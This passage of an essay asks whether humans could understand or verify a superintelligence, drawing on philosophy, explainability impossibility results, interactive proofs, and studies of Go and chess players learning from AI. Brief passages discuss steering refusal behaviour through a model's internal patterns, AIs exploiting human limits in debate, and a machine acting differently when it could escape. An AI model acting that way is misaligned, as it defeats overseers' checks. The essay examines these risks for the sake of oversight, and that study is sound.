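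Deutsch's version survives the objection about rule-following better than Sullivan's, because it says that people create explanations, which Rule 110 doesn't do. But Turing's proof is about computing, so it doesn't support this version. The best evidence for Deutsch is probably the history of science. People whose brains evolved to hunt, gather and gossip have explained starlight, heredity and the behaviour of electrons. This is impressive evidence that human understanding reaches very far. It is weaker evidence that nothing lies beyond it, because the history of science contains only the ideas that people were able to form.

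### An explanation ten billion words long

Suppose that universality is true, and that a superintelligence writes an honest explanation of one of its ideas. The shortest version a person could follow is ten billion words long. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day reads 43.8 million words a year, and would need about 228 years to finish. A reader who began at 20 and died at 80 would have covered about a quarter of it and forgotten most of that. No human would ever understand the idea, even though it is comprehensible in principle.

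However, the length of an explanation depends on which concepts the reader already has. In 1865, James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electricity and magnetism in 20 equations. Oliver Heaviside later used vectors to rewrite the core of it as four. Students have to learn vectors first, but they can also use them in mechanics and the study of fluids. A superintelligence that wanted people to understand could look for concepts that shorten its explanation in the same way. It might not always find them, and there are mathematical proofs that explanation has limits.

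Hanson answers the problem of length by arguing that individuals can handle only so much complexity, but humanity as a whole has no such limit. Groups already understand things that no member does, such as the Boeing 747, Sullivan's example. In the debate among Finney and colleagues, Sullivan added that a company's chief executive makes decisions based on superhuman amounts of earlier processing by other people. Boeing as a whole understands aircraft by the test of new problems, since it can design a new one.

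A thousand people could divide up the ten billion words and finish reading in 83 days. If each then wrote a 1,000-word summary, anyone could read all the summaries in just over a week. This works well if the explanation divides into fairly independent parts, as the design of an aircraft does. The engineers who design the wing need to know the engine's weight and thrust, but not how its fuel pump works.

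This approach works badly if the important points are in the connections between details. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs, and reading both parts of every pair to see how they fit together would take about 228,000 years of reading. Engineers also design aircraft in separable parts partly because they couldn't cope otherwise. A superintelligence would have less need to organise its ideas that way, so it might have to work out a second version, in separable parts, for human readers.

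A group, like an individual, can carry out a computation without understanding it. If all eight billion people on Earth shared the trillion operations behind an AI model's next word, each would have 125 to do. At ten seconds per operation, they would need about 21 minutes per word, even if passing on the results took no time. They would then know the word, but none of them would know why the model produced it.

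Hanson is right that groups extend what people can understand, perhaps enormously. But any one person who asks what a Singularity was like may be unable to understand what a group can. That person would get a summary and have to trust the people who wrote it.

### Concepts that people might be unable to form

Supporters of cognitive closure think that even a reader with unlimited time couldn't understand some ideas. The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the standard definition in a 1989 article, "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" A type of mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't produce an understanding of that property. In McGinn's example, a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives could think about colours and tables but never about atoms, even though atoms are real.

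McGinn argues that human minds cannot understand whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. People know their own experiences by introspection, which reveals nothing about the brain. They know brains through their senses, which show them only objects in space. He thinks neither route can lead to a concept that connects experience to the brain. He doesn't consider the property mysterious in itself, and a differently built mind might find it easy to understand.

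This example is hard to judge because a problem nobody has solved looks much the same as one nobody can solve. Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that the usual comparison with animals fails. A monkey can't understand the answer to a question about electrons, but it can't understand the question either, so it isn't puzzled. People understand the question about consciousness well enough to argue over it. This objection weakens McGinn's case, but it doesn't address questions that nobody has thought to ask. A person can also understand a question without being able to follow the answer, as small children often do.

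Hanson used the example of children to argue for the opposite conclusion. In July 1998, a contributor to the mailing list compared people trying to understand posthumans to children trying to understand adults. Hanson replied that children work at this full time and nearly all succeed, at which point "we call them adults". He inferred that people could understand posthumans if they put in enough time. But children succeed partly because their brains mature. A person who came to understand posthumans by growing into one would have become an insider, and people who had not changed would understand posthumans no better than before.

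Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) contains a version of the example in which no one grows up. Nagel imagines a species whose members all have a permanent mental age of nine. They could speak a language that people could translate, and they could study the world, but they would never understand Maxwell's equations or general relativity. If a philosopher among them decided that whatever they couldn't conceive of made no sense, the philosopher would be wrong. Nagel thinks ordinary humans could be similarly limited compared with some higher beings.

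Nagel's nine-year-olds are a better comparison than the goldfish because they have general language and some abstract reasoning. They directly challenge Hanson's view that crossing a single threshold is enough. A defender of universality would have to say that they could understand relativity, given a few centuries and a good teacher. That is far from obvious, though not absurd, since many nine-year-olds can learn more than adults expect. Nobody can test it, because real children's minds mature as they grow up.

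Vinge was less confident than McGinn and had only an intuition to set against Hanson's argument. He based it partly on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, particularly an analogy with distributed systems, in which many linked computers work on one task. In reply, Hanson accepted that higher technologies might make possible "styles of cognition" radically different from the human one.

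That concession weakens Hanson's argument only slightly. A mind could produce its ideas in a very strange way and still put them into words. Pocket calculators, for example, work in binary, which few of their users could follow, but they display ordinary numbers. Vinge's intuition can be right only if at least some of the strangeness is in the ideas themselves.

### The talking lion and the untranslatable language

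Wittgenstein's remark about the talking lion comes soon after a passage about travellers in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In that passage, a visitor to a country with entirely strange traditions may master its language and still not understand its people. "We cannot find our feet with them", Wittgenstein writes. In the same way, a listener could translate each of the lion's sentences and still not understand what the lion meant.

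Travellers often overcome this, usually by staying longer and joining in. Nobody can join a pride of lions like that, and joining a society of superintelligences might be harder still. But people do learn a lot about foreign ways of life from books and patient friends, so the remark supports the view that understanding has degrees much better than the view that there is an absolute barrier to it.

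Donald Davidson argued in his 1974 paper "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" that the idea of a wholly untranslatable language is confused. To recognise sounds as speech, a listener has to treat the speaker as saying something. That requires guessing what the speaker believes and wants, which requires a rough translation of some sentences. The listener has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about many ordinary things, such as whether it is raining. Otherwise the listener could not separate what the words mean from what the speaker believes. If every attempt at translation failed, Davidson argued, the listener would have just as much reason to doubt that the sounds were speech at all.

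Linear A, an undeciphered script from ancient Crete, is not a counterexample to Davidson's argument. Scholars are sure that it is writing, but they have already translated a little of it, since they can read its numerals and see that many of the tablets are accounts. The argument also concerns languages that nobody could translate, not ones that nobody has translated yet.

Davidson considered a way around his argument that resembles the go-betweens in Hutter's virtual society. In his example, people can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but Plutonian is too different from English for people to translate. Davidson asked how people would know that the Saturnians were really translating Plutonian. The Saturnians could say so, and people might reasonably believe them, especially if Saturnian reports of what the Plutonians planned to do kept turning out to be true. People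 would then have good evidence of a language they couldn't translate, though they would be relying on testimony.

Davidson's argument also leaves room for a language that people can translate only in part. Nagel's nine-year-olds could translate most of what adults say about food, weather and each other, but not what they say about physics. A superintelligence that learned English might seem fluent while leaving out whatever English couldn't express. Davidson gives a good reason to doubt that people could identify a mind as a speaker and understand nothing it said, but total incomprehension was always the least plausible form of the sceptical claim.

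The philosopher David Roden thinks nobody can settle the matter in advance. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), he defines posthumans as descendants of present-day humans, or of their technology, that have become independent of human society. He rejects attempts, including Davidson's, to prove from general principles that any such being would have to be interpretable, but he doesn't claim that posthumans would be unintelligible. He thinks people could find out only by making some or by becoming posthuman themselves.

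This position is sensible for the full range of possible minds, but it may be too cautious for a particular machine that people are about to build. They would know something about how it was made and what it had learned from, and they could examine its less capable predecessors.

### Looking for alien concepts inside AI models

Sullivan noted, as a corollary of his claim that all minds share the same area of comprehensibility, that he might never know if he was wrong. Nobody can give an example of a concept that humans can't form, because explaining it would require forming the concept. But it may be possible to point to one without understanding it. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose looking for such concepts inside large language models, the kind of AI that learns mainly by predicting text.

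A language model represents what it reads as lists of numbers, and researchers have found patterns in these numbers that match human ideas. Removing one such pattern made a model refuse requests much less often, and adding it made the model refuse more often. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether a model might also use patterns for which people have no adequate concept, which they call "xeno-representations".

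An investigator could locate a pattern of this kind, measure when it is active, and see what happens when they strengthen or suppress it, without being able to say what it means. The proposed search therefore starts with the model instead of a human idea. Researchers would look for a pattern that recurs across many texts, change it, and compare the effects with those of random changes of similar size. The pattern would become a candidate if its effects stayed the same while every attempt to describe its meaning gave a weak or unstable answer.

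The paper also gives a mathematical argument that there are more possible distinctions than human language can practically describe. There are only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers. If a model's internal state could take infinitely many values, there would be more ways of dividing those states into two groups than there are descriptions. A real computer has finitely many states, so for it the argument is about how long the descriptions must be. A system with 300 possible states allows 2³⁰⁰ groups of states, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, and most of these groups have no description much shorter than a list of which states they include.

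This is correct, but it provides almost no evidence of alien concepts. There are also 2³⁰⁰ ways to choose some pebbles from a pile of 300, and for nearly all of them there is nothing to understand beyond which pebbles were chosen. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most such divisions are arbitrary, and they count a pattern as a representation only if the model reliably uses it. They say it is an empirical question whether any trained model uses one that people can't interpret.

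A stronger argument is that researchers have mostly found familiar concepts so far because many of their methods start with a human label. To find a pattern for deception, for instance, researchers collect examples of deceptive and honest text and look for a difference in the model's internal numbers. This kind of search can't find a concept nobody has thought of. But models also learn mostly from human writing, so most of the concepts they contain may in fact be human ones.

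In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, the same pattern responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that seems about to end but doesn't, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, a late branch that changes a program's result, and a picture in which the obvious object turns out to be background. A person would probably say these all involve a broken expectation, but the model might be tracking something more precise that this phrase only approximates.

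Even then, the lack of a word would not show that people couldn't learn the concept. Russian speakers have to choose between separate words for light and dark blue, and English speakers can learn the difference even though they can call both blue. Researchers could give the model's pattern a made-up name, show people hundreds of cases in which it was active or inactive, and ask them to predict new ones. If people learned to do this and could use the idea on problems of their own, the concept would have been unfamiliar but learnable. If many people with good teachers repeatedly failed, that would be the first direct evidence of cognitive closure, although a defender of universality could always argue that they needed more time.

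## Mathematical results: what a stronger mind can prove or explain to a weaker one

A teaching experiment cannot show that people would still fail with more time, but a proof might. Several computer scientists have tried to prove that an advanced AI could not fully explain itself to people. Other mathematical results, most of them decades old, are more encouraging about how much a weaker mind can learn from a stronger one that may be lying.

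### Yampolskiy's two impossibility claims

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the broadest claims in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He calls it incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation. The definitions are nearly equivalent, though the first concerns the explainer and the second the listener. Both are very strict, because an explanation fails if it leaves out one minor factor.

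His main example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about each applicant to decide who gets a mortgage. Listing all hundred facts and every weight in the network would be accurate but useless as an explanation. Naming only the top one or two would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the others also contributed and could have changed the decision.

The applicant may not need either. "You would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher and nothing else had changed" is short, and anyone who can run the network can check whether it is exactly true. It leaves out most of what the network does, but it is still a true and useful statement about this decision.

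Yampolskiy compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing information, to show that the difficulty is more than practical. No lossless method can shorten every message. For example, there are eight messages of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter ones: the empty message, two with one digit and four with two. A method that shortened all eight would have to give two of them the same short version, and a reader couldn't tell which one to restore. In general, there are 2ᴺ messages of N digits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones. A method can shorten fewer than one in 512 of the N-digit messages by ten digits or more.

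This counting argument is sound, but it covers all possible messages, and nearly all of those look like sequences of coin tosses. Compression programs work well on English because English is full of patterns, and most decisions worth explaining probably are too. Yampolskiy considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain, and objects that it would sometimes have to pass up the best decision, which might be unsafe. That is a real drawback, but the counting argument doesn't show how large it would be.

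Compression is also a poor model of explanation. Hutter pointed out, in discussing his virtual society, that perfectly compressed information looks like noise, so the shortest accurate account of a decision would probably be one of the hardest to read. Teachers usually make a difficult idea easier by adding examples and intermediate steps, which makes the account longer.

In arguing for incomprehensibility, Yampolskiy treats the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision is correct. For example, a chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. The proof has to cover every possible reply. If the opponent had three legal replies at each of 11 turns, the proof would contain 3¹¹ = 177,147 lines of play, and few people would get through them. Similarly, one could rewrite any neural network as an enormous tree of "if"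 statements, which people could read but not understand.

Yampolskiy's remaining arguments are weaker. One uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. He treats decisions as mathematical statements and explanations as proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He admits that this mapping need not preserve what the decisions are about. But a decision is the output of a finished computation, so a full record of the steps always proves that the program gives this output for this input. Gödel's theorem might still apply to the claim that the decision was the best possible, but then the superintelligence couldn't prove it in that formal system either.

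He also argues that a human mind has a finite number of states, so it can't fully understand a mind that has many more. By that standard, hardly anyone would understand addition, because there are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits and nobody could memorise all the answers. Yet children learn a single method that works for every pair. Finally, he predicts a barrier at concepts that require an IQ above 250, because nobody has scored that high. But IQ scores compare people with one another and don't measure how difficult a concept is.

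Yampolskiy accepts that people with infinite time would in theory belong to the same class of computers as a superintelligence. His claim is therefore about what people could do in practice, and his best argument for it is the length of the explanation.

### What a complete explanation would cost

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a precise version of the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler program that imitates the AI, and measures the complexity of each by the length of the shortest program that produces the same outputs (its Kolmogorov complexity). Any imitation significantly simpler than the AI must differ from it on at least one input. If such an imitation always agreed with the AI, it would give a program for the AI shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

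The theorem does not establish how many errors there are or whether they matter. "Every year divisible by four is a leap year" is simpler than the full calendar rule, which excludes most century years. The simple rule is wrong for 1900 and 2100 but right for every year in between. Someone who knows where it fails loses very little by using it. Rao also proves that explanations of limited complexity do at least as well, on average, when they cover only cases close to a particular input as when they cover every case.

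In May 2026, Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, added the quality of the AI's answers to the trade-off. They argue that four conditions cannot all hold at once:

- The AI works in a complex environment.
- It performs well there.
- People can interpret the explanation of its behaviour.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

An explanation is completely faithful if someone who has it, along with fixed rules for reading it, can calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as they like.

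Because interpretability is hard to define, Suzuki and Wang use length as a stand-in. A short explanation may still be baffling, but people can read and remember only so much, so an interpretable explanation has to be fairly short. If no short faithful explanation exists, no interpretable one does either. They argue that this holds even though a long, repetitive text can be easy to understand, because such a text always has a short equivalent, such as "'01' written a million times."

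The proof works by turning an explanation into a code. Let x be a question and y a good answer to it. Someone with a faithful explanation of how the AI responds to x can calculate how likely it is to give each answer, and can then assign short codewords to likely answers and long ones to unlikely answers. An answer with a probability of one in eight needs about three binary digits, and an answer with probability Q needs about −log₂ Q. The explanation and the codeword together are enough to reconstruct y. Their combined length therefore can't be much less than C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Leaving out some small terms,

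length of explanation − log₂ Q(y | x) ≥ C(y | x).

An AI that performs well gives good answers a high probability, which makes the codeword short. In a complex environment C(y | x) is large, so the explanation must supply the remaining length. Complexity alone does not require a long explanation. A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses is complex, but "every toss is fair" completely explains a perfect forecaster of the tosses, because the codeword takes up 1,000 digits.

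Suppose the shortest program for a good answer has 10,000 bits and the codeword has 2,000. The explanation then needs at least about 8,000 bits. At seven bits per character, that is around 1,140 characters, or less than a page.

This example also shows how little the theorem guarantees. A program can always produce an answer by printing it, so C(y | x) is never much greater than the answer's length. The theorem's minimum length for an explanation is therefore never much greater than the length of a single answer, which chatbot users routinely read. A faithful explanation of a real AI may well have to be vastly longer, but this inequality doesn't prove it.

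Suzuki and Wang give an example of an explanation that is too long. A model's own code and weights describe its behaviour faithfully, but even a small model with seven billion weights takes up 56 billion binary digits, at eight digits per weight. A person reading day and night at normal speed would get through about 4 billion a year and need 14 years to finish. They could not be expected to memorise it either, since the record for digits of pi is 70,000, equivalent to at most 233,000 binary digits. The example does not rule out other faithful explanations that people could read.

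Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can measure how complex a real environment is in the required sense. They find it plausible that human language is complex enough, because no program wrote good text before large language models. They recommend giving up on complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the purpose at hand. They leave the limits of partly faithful explanations to future work.

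### "Check-but-never-Know"

In February 2026, Li, who works at ByteDance, argued in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that people could check whether a superintelligence had succeeded but could not understand how it had done so.

Li's argument starts from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum heat a device must release to erase one bit of information. A mind with a limited power supply can therefore process only so much information per second. Li calls this limit the "Semantic Constant" and assumes that it also limits how complex a step the mind can grasp in a single thought. To understand a machine's strategy, people would have to break it into steps below their own limit. If it can't be broken up, they can only see that it works and memorise the result. Li's main evidence is move 37 in one of the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 games, a move that experts at first took for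 a mistake.

Landauer's principle is well-established physics, but most of the rest is assertion. Li introduces the limit on thought as a postulate and states the consequences for superintelligence as corollaries without proving them. The conclusion also holds only if a superintelligence's strategies have no explanation in steps that people can follow, and nobody has shown this, even for AlphaGo's strategies.

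The limit is also too high to explain why people would fail to follow a superintelligence. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and at body temperature the formula allows it about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. By Suzuki and Wang's figures, a person reads about 130 bits per second. Memory, attention and lifespan would stop people long before this limit did. The formula depends only on power, temperature and time, so a 2,000-watt room heater has a limit roughly a hundred times higher than a human brain's.

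Li is still right that checking an answer can be much easier than knowing how to find it. One multiplication is enough to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but it doesn't show how anyone found the two factors. Mathematicians have proved theorems about this kind of checking.

### A weak verifier and an all-powerful liar

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier has little computing power but can ask questions and toss coins. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true statement, and no prover, even a dishonest one, may have more than a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

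The standard example is about graphs, which here means sets of numbered dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs have the same shape if someone can turn one into the other by renumbering its dots. To prove that two graphs have the same shape, the prover only has to show the right renumbering. Proving that they have different shapes seems much harder, because it means ruling out every renumbering, and 20 dots allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. With an interactive proof, the verifier can avoid that work:

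1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick graph A or graph B.
2. The verifier renumbers the dots of that graph at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover has to say whether it came from A or B.
4. They repeat this with new coin tosses, and the verifier rejects the claim after any wrong answer.

Suppose A is a row of four dots, with lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and B is a star, with lines from dot 1 to each of the others. If the verifier picks B, the shuffled graph might have the lines 3–1, 3–2 and 3–4. The prover sees a dot with three lines, which A doesn't have, and correctly answers B. A prover with unlimited computing power can do this without error for graphs of any size.

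Suppose instead that the prover is lying and B is also a row, with lines 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3. Whichever graph the verifier picks, the prover sees a randomly numbered row, such as 4–1, 1–3 and 3–2, which is equally likely to have come from A or B. However intelligent the prover is, it can only guess, because the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin toss. The prover's chance of passing all 20 rounds is (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

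Yampolskiy worries that a superintelligence could tailor believable lies to each listener. In the graph test, however, the verifier's gullibility makes no difference, as long as the verifier follows the steps and keeps the coin tosses secret.

The verifier learns that the shapes differ but not how. The prover's correct answers only repeat coin tosses the verifier already knew. Cryptographers call a proof "zero-knowledge" if it conveys nothing except that the statement is true, and this one qualifies as long as the verifier follows the rules.

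People could use the same method to test whether a superintelligence perceives something they can't. Suppose it claims that two recordings that sound identical to every human are different. Someone could repeatedly toss a coin to choose a recording, play it and ask the superintelligence which one it was. Twenty correct answers in a row would be strong evidence of a real difference, assuming that nothing else had given the choice away. People could therefore verify that the difference exists without knowing what it is, but the test doesn't imply that they would be unable to understand it.

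### IP = PSPACE

Interactive proofs work for far more than graphs. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed a technique that Adi Shamir used in 1990 to prove that IP = PSPACE, meaning that two classes of yes-or-no questions are identical. IP contains the questions for which a prover can convince a verifier whose working time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with memory limited in the same way, however long the calculation takes.

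One question in PSPACE is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Nobody knows a quick way to answer this for large boards. A single reply among billions can make a claim of a forced win false, and a verifier who tried replies at random would probably miss it. The technique avoids this by rewriting the claim as algebra, where one false statement leads to others that are easier to catch.

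For example, the prover has to add up x + 2y + xy over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the total is 7, but the prover claims it is 8.

1. The verifier asks for a formula in x that gives the subtotal over both values of y. The true formula is 3x + 2, which gives 2 + 5 = 7. To defend a total of 8, the prover has to send a false one, such as 4x + 2, which gives 2 + 6 = 8.
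2. The verifier picks a random number, say x = 10. The false formula gives 42 there and the true one gives 32. The prover now has to defend 42.
3. For x = 10, the prover sends a formula in y, such as 12y + 15, which gives 15 + 27 = 42. The true formula is 12y + 10.
4. The verifier picks y = 7, where the false formula gives 99. The original expression gives 10 + 14 + 70 = 94, so the verifier has caught the lie.

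The lie could have gone undetected only if a false formula had happened to agree with the true one at the verifier's random number. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so this is very unlikely if the verifier picks from a large range. Adding up the four cases directly would have been easier in this two-variable example, but with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ cases, and the exchange takes only 100 rounds.

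A person with an ordinary computer could therefore, in principle, check a superintelligence's answers to questions that no human-built computer could ever work through, without trusting the superintelligence. They could become almost certain that a Hex position was a win without getting any better at Hex.

A related theorem shows that a prover can rewrite any formal proof in a longer form that a checker can test by reading only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen digits. The test rejects a false proof at least half the time, and repeating it makes accepting a false proof as unlikely as the checker wants. If a ten-billion-word explanation were a formal proof in this form, people could check it almost at once, but they would have read almost none of it.

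These methods need a precisely stated claim. They can be applied to "this position is a win", but not to "this society is flourishing" until someone defines flourishing. Even then, the formal version may not mean what people think it means. The same risk applies to mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Even a true statement can serve a hidden purpose, like the advice of Vinge's imagined prisoner.

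### What a description requires

The negative and positive results are compatible because they concern different tasks. Yampolskiy, Rao, and Suzuki and Wang ask for a complete and faithful explanation of a system's own behaviour. Interactive proofs establish that a well-defined statement is true without telling the verifier why. A superintelligence could describe what it sees without doing either.

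A superintelligence could report how many machines there were, what they were building and what had changed since last year, even if nobody could fully explain the superintelligence itself. A traveller can likewise describe Venice without explaining how their own brain produces the description. The limits on explanation matter more when the report is about minds, and much of a Singularity would take place inside minds. Even so, biographers write informative books about people without being able to predict every decision their subjects made.

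Interactive proofs are too narrow a model for describing a Singularity to humans. They begin with a statement the verifier already has, but a good description also tells people things they would never have thought to ask about. A superintelligence would have to choose those things and put them in words people could use, and no theorem about verification guarantees that it could.

Human experts often give laymen useful partial explanations. A cardiologist can tell a patient that a clot has blocked an artery and that a drug will make further clots less likely. The patient may know no chemistry, but can work out that cuts might bleed for longer and that the dentist should know about the drug. Being able to apply the explanation to new problems shows that the patient has understood part of it, even though a complete account would fill many textbooks.

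Yampolskiy would count this as an inaccurate explanation, and he thinks there is a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it. But his own example suggests that partial explanations vary a great deal in value. Parents may tell a small child that babies come from a seed from the father and an egg from the mother, or that a stork brings them. Both answers are simple and incomplete, but only the first could help the child work out why a baby might resemble both parents.

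The comparison with human experts may be too favourable. A cardiologist was once a layman, and patients can ask another doctor for a second opinion, but people might have to ask another superintelligence to check a superintelligence's account. Some researchers have proposed letting AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. Yampolskiy finds this proposal surprising, given how well AIs might learn to exploit people's limitations.

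People could also test a partial account of a machine's behaviour themselves, without fully understanding the machine. If a simple description correctly predicted what the machine did in each of 300 randomly selected cases, they could be about 95% confident that the description was wrong in fewer than 1% of such cases. But the test would probably miss a rare exception, such as the machine behaving differently when it had a chance to escape.

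## Experiments: machines that outplay people as their teachers

People who can predict what a machine will do have understood something about it. A harder test of their understanding is whether they can get better at the machine's task by learning from it. Chess and Go suit this test well because programs have been far stronger than any human at both games for years.

### Michie's criterion

In 1988, the British AI researcher Donald Michie distinguished three levels of machine learning. A weak system gets better at its task as it receives more data. A strong system also outputs what it has learned in a form people can read. An ultra-strong system can teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than if they had studied only the same data. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) classifies AlphaGo as weak.

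*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) expresses the criterion as the difference between two groups' performance on new problems. Researchers randomly assign people to study either examples alone or the machine's explanation, then test both groups.

effect of the explanation = average score of the taught group − average score of the self-study group

Suppose both groups would have scored 50% at the start. If the taught group now scores 70% and the self-study group 75%, the explanation did harm, even though the people who received it improved and might well praise it.

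The criterion is a better test than asking people whether an explanation was clear, because an explanation can feel clear to someone who can't use it. Similarly, the programmers in METR's trial felt that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. People who know little about a subject are also poor at noticing what they have missed. However, someone can meet the criterion by recognising familiar patterns without understanding why the answers are right, so the test is more convincing when the new problems are less like the old ones.

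Michie hoped that machines would teach people things no human had known. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) describes a project to build software that could tutor experts in subjects "beyond unaided human grasp". The project used chess endings for which a computer had already worked out the result of every position. The endgame scholar A. J. Roycroft studied the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight, but a test showed that he had only partly mastered it.

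The project moved on to a harder ending, two bishops against a queen, with about a hundred million positions. Michie and Hayes-Michie asked 13 grandmasters to divide one of the longest solutions into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked them not to make the comments public. The report attributes this to awe at the problem's complexity, although the grandmasters may also have had other priorities. Anyone could use the database to find out whether a position was won, how many moves the win would take and which move was best, but its perfect answers came without explanations.

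King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, similarly hopes that machines will investigate systems too complicated for unaided human science. King's definition of an AI scientist covers forming hypotheses, carrying out experiments and revising theories. It doesn't require people to learn anything from the results, so a machine could be an excellent scientist by this definition and still fail Michie's test.

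### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players knew this kind of move well on lower lines, but on the fifth line it seemed to give the opponent too much territory along the side. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply and lost the game. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

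AlphaGo included a network trained on human games to predict human moves. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, this network estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. The figure measures how unusual the move was, not how hard it was to understand. Professionals soon suggested reasons for it, mainly that the stone worked well with AlphaGo's positions elsewhere on the board, though nobody could be sure these reasons matched the program's calculations.

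In 2017, a newer version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke's reaction that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games, beat that version 89–11.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* points out that no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. On the Elo scale, a difference of 1,285 points means that the weaker player should win about one game in 1,600. But a rating only measures how often a player wins, not whether the loser could follow the winner's ideas afterwards.

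### What Go professionals learned

Professionals began to study with Go programs soon after these defeats. They aren't allowed to use programs during official games, so any improvement in those games comes from what they have learned. Researchers can measure it by running a strong program on old games. If the program's best move gives a 55% chance of winning and the human's move gives 52%, the gap for that move is three percentage points. Counting wins wouldn't work, because one player still loses each game even if everyone improves.

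Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, measured this gap for about 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals played between 2014 and 2020. After AlphaGo beat Lee, players could study its moves, but the gap barely changed for a year and a half. It narrowed clearly after October 2017, when the free program Leela Zero came out. Leela Zero shows its candidate moves, its estimated chance of winning with each, and its predicted continuation of the game. Shin and colleagues concluded that players had learned from the program's reasoning and not just from its moves.

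They also used military service as a natural experiment. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months, and players in the army had little or no access to Go programs. Their moves did not improve over the same period. The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of losing the programs, since conscripts also had little time to practise and could play at most about one official game a month.

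"Reasoning" may also be the wrong word for what Leela Zero added, because it shows numbers and sequences of moves but doesn't give reasons for them. Players could also use it to analyze any position, including those where they had just made a mistake. Players who watched AlphaGo could only guess what it would have done if its opponent had played differently. Being able to analyze positions of their choice might explain as much of the players' improvement as seeing the numbers and moves did.

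Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar improvement in 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals. Before programs became available, the average move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best. The gap then shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30%. Players made fewer large errors and more often picked the program's first choice. Players of all skill levels improved, but the less skilled improved most, and younger players improved more than older ones.

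A longer record makes it less likely that this was part of an older trend. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), which Shin co-wrote, covers more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play stayed roughly flat for 66 years and rose after 2016. Players also made more moves that had never appeared in earlier games, and these were better than the new moves of previous years. Novelty alone doesn't prove that players worked the ideas out for themselves, because a player could have seen a program make a move that no human had played in a recorded game.

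The best reason for doubt is that the improvement in Shin, Kim and Kim's data was almost entirely in each player's first 50 moves. From there to move 140, the quality of play was about the same as before AlphaGo. Openings recur from game to game, so a player can memorise a program's recommendations, but by the middle of the game nearly every position is new. If players had absorbed the programs' general principles, their middle game should have improved too. Any improvement there may have been too small to see, since the middle game also depends heavily on calculation, in which people have little hope of catching up with the programs.

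### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A chess experiment comes closer to testing understanding, because the researchers chose what to teach and tested it on new positions. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They published a revised version in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

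AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and its search explores possible lines of play. Schut and colleagues assumed that a weighted sum of the network's numbers could measure how strongly a concept is present in a position. To find the weights, they compared the line AlphaZero preferred with several it rejected. The preferred line had to score higher at every step, as it would with sums of 2, 4 and 7 against 1, 3 and 2 for a rejected line. For plans that work by preventing something, the preferred line had to score lower. Many sets of weights can meet these conditions, so the researchers took the one with the smallest total, which leaves most of the numbers out.

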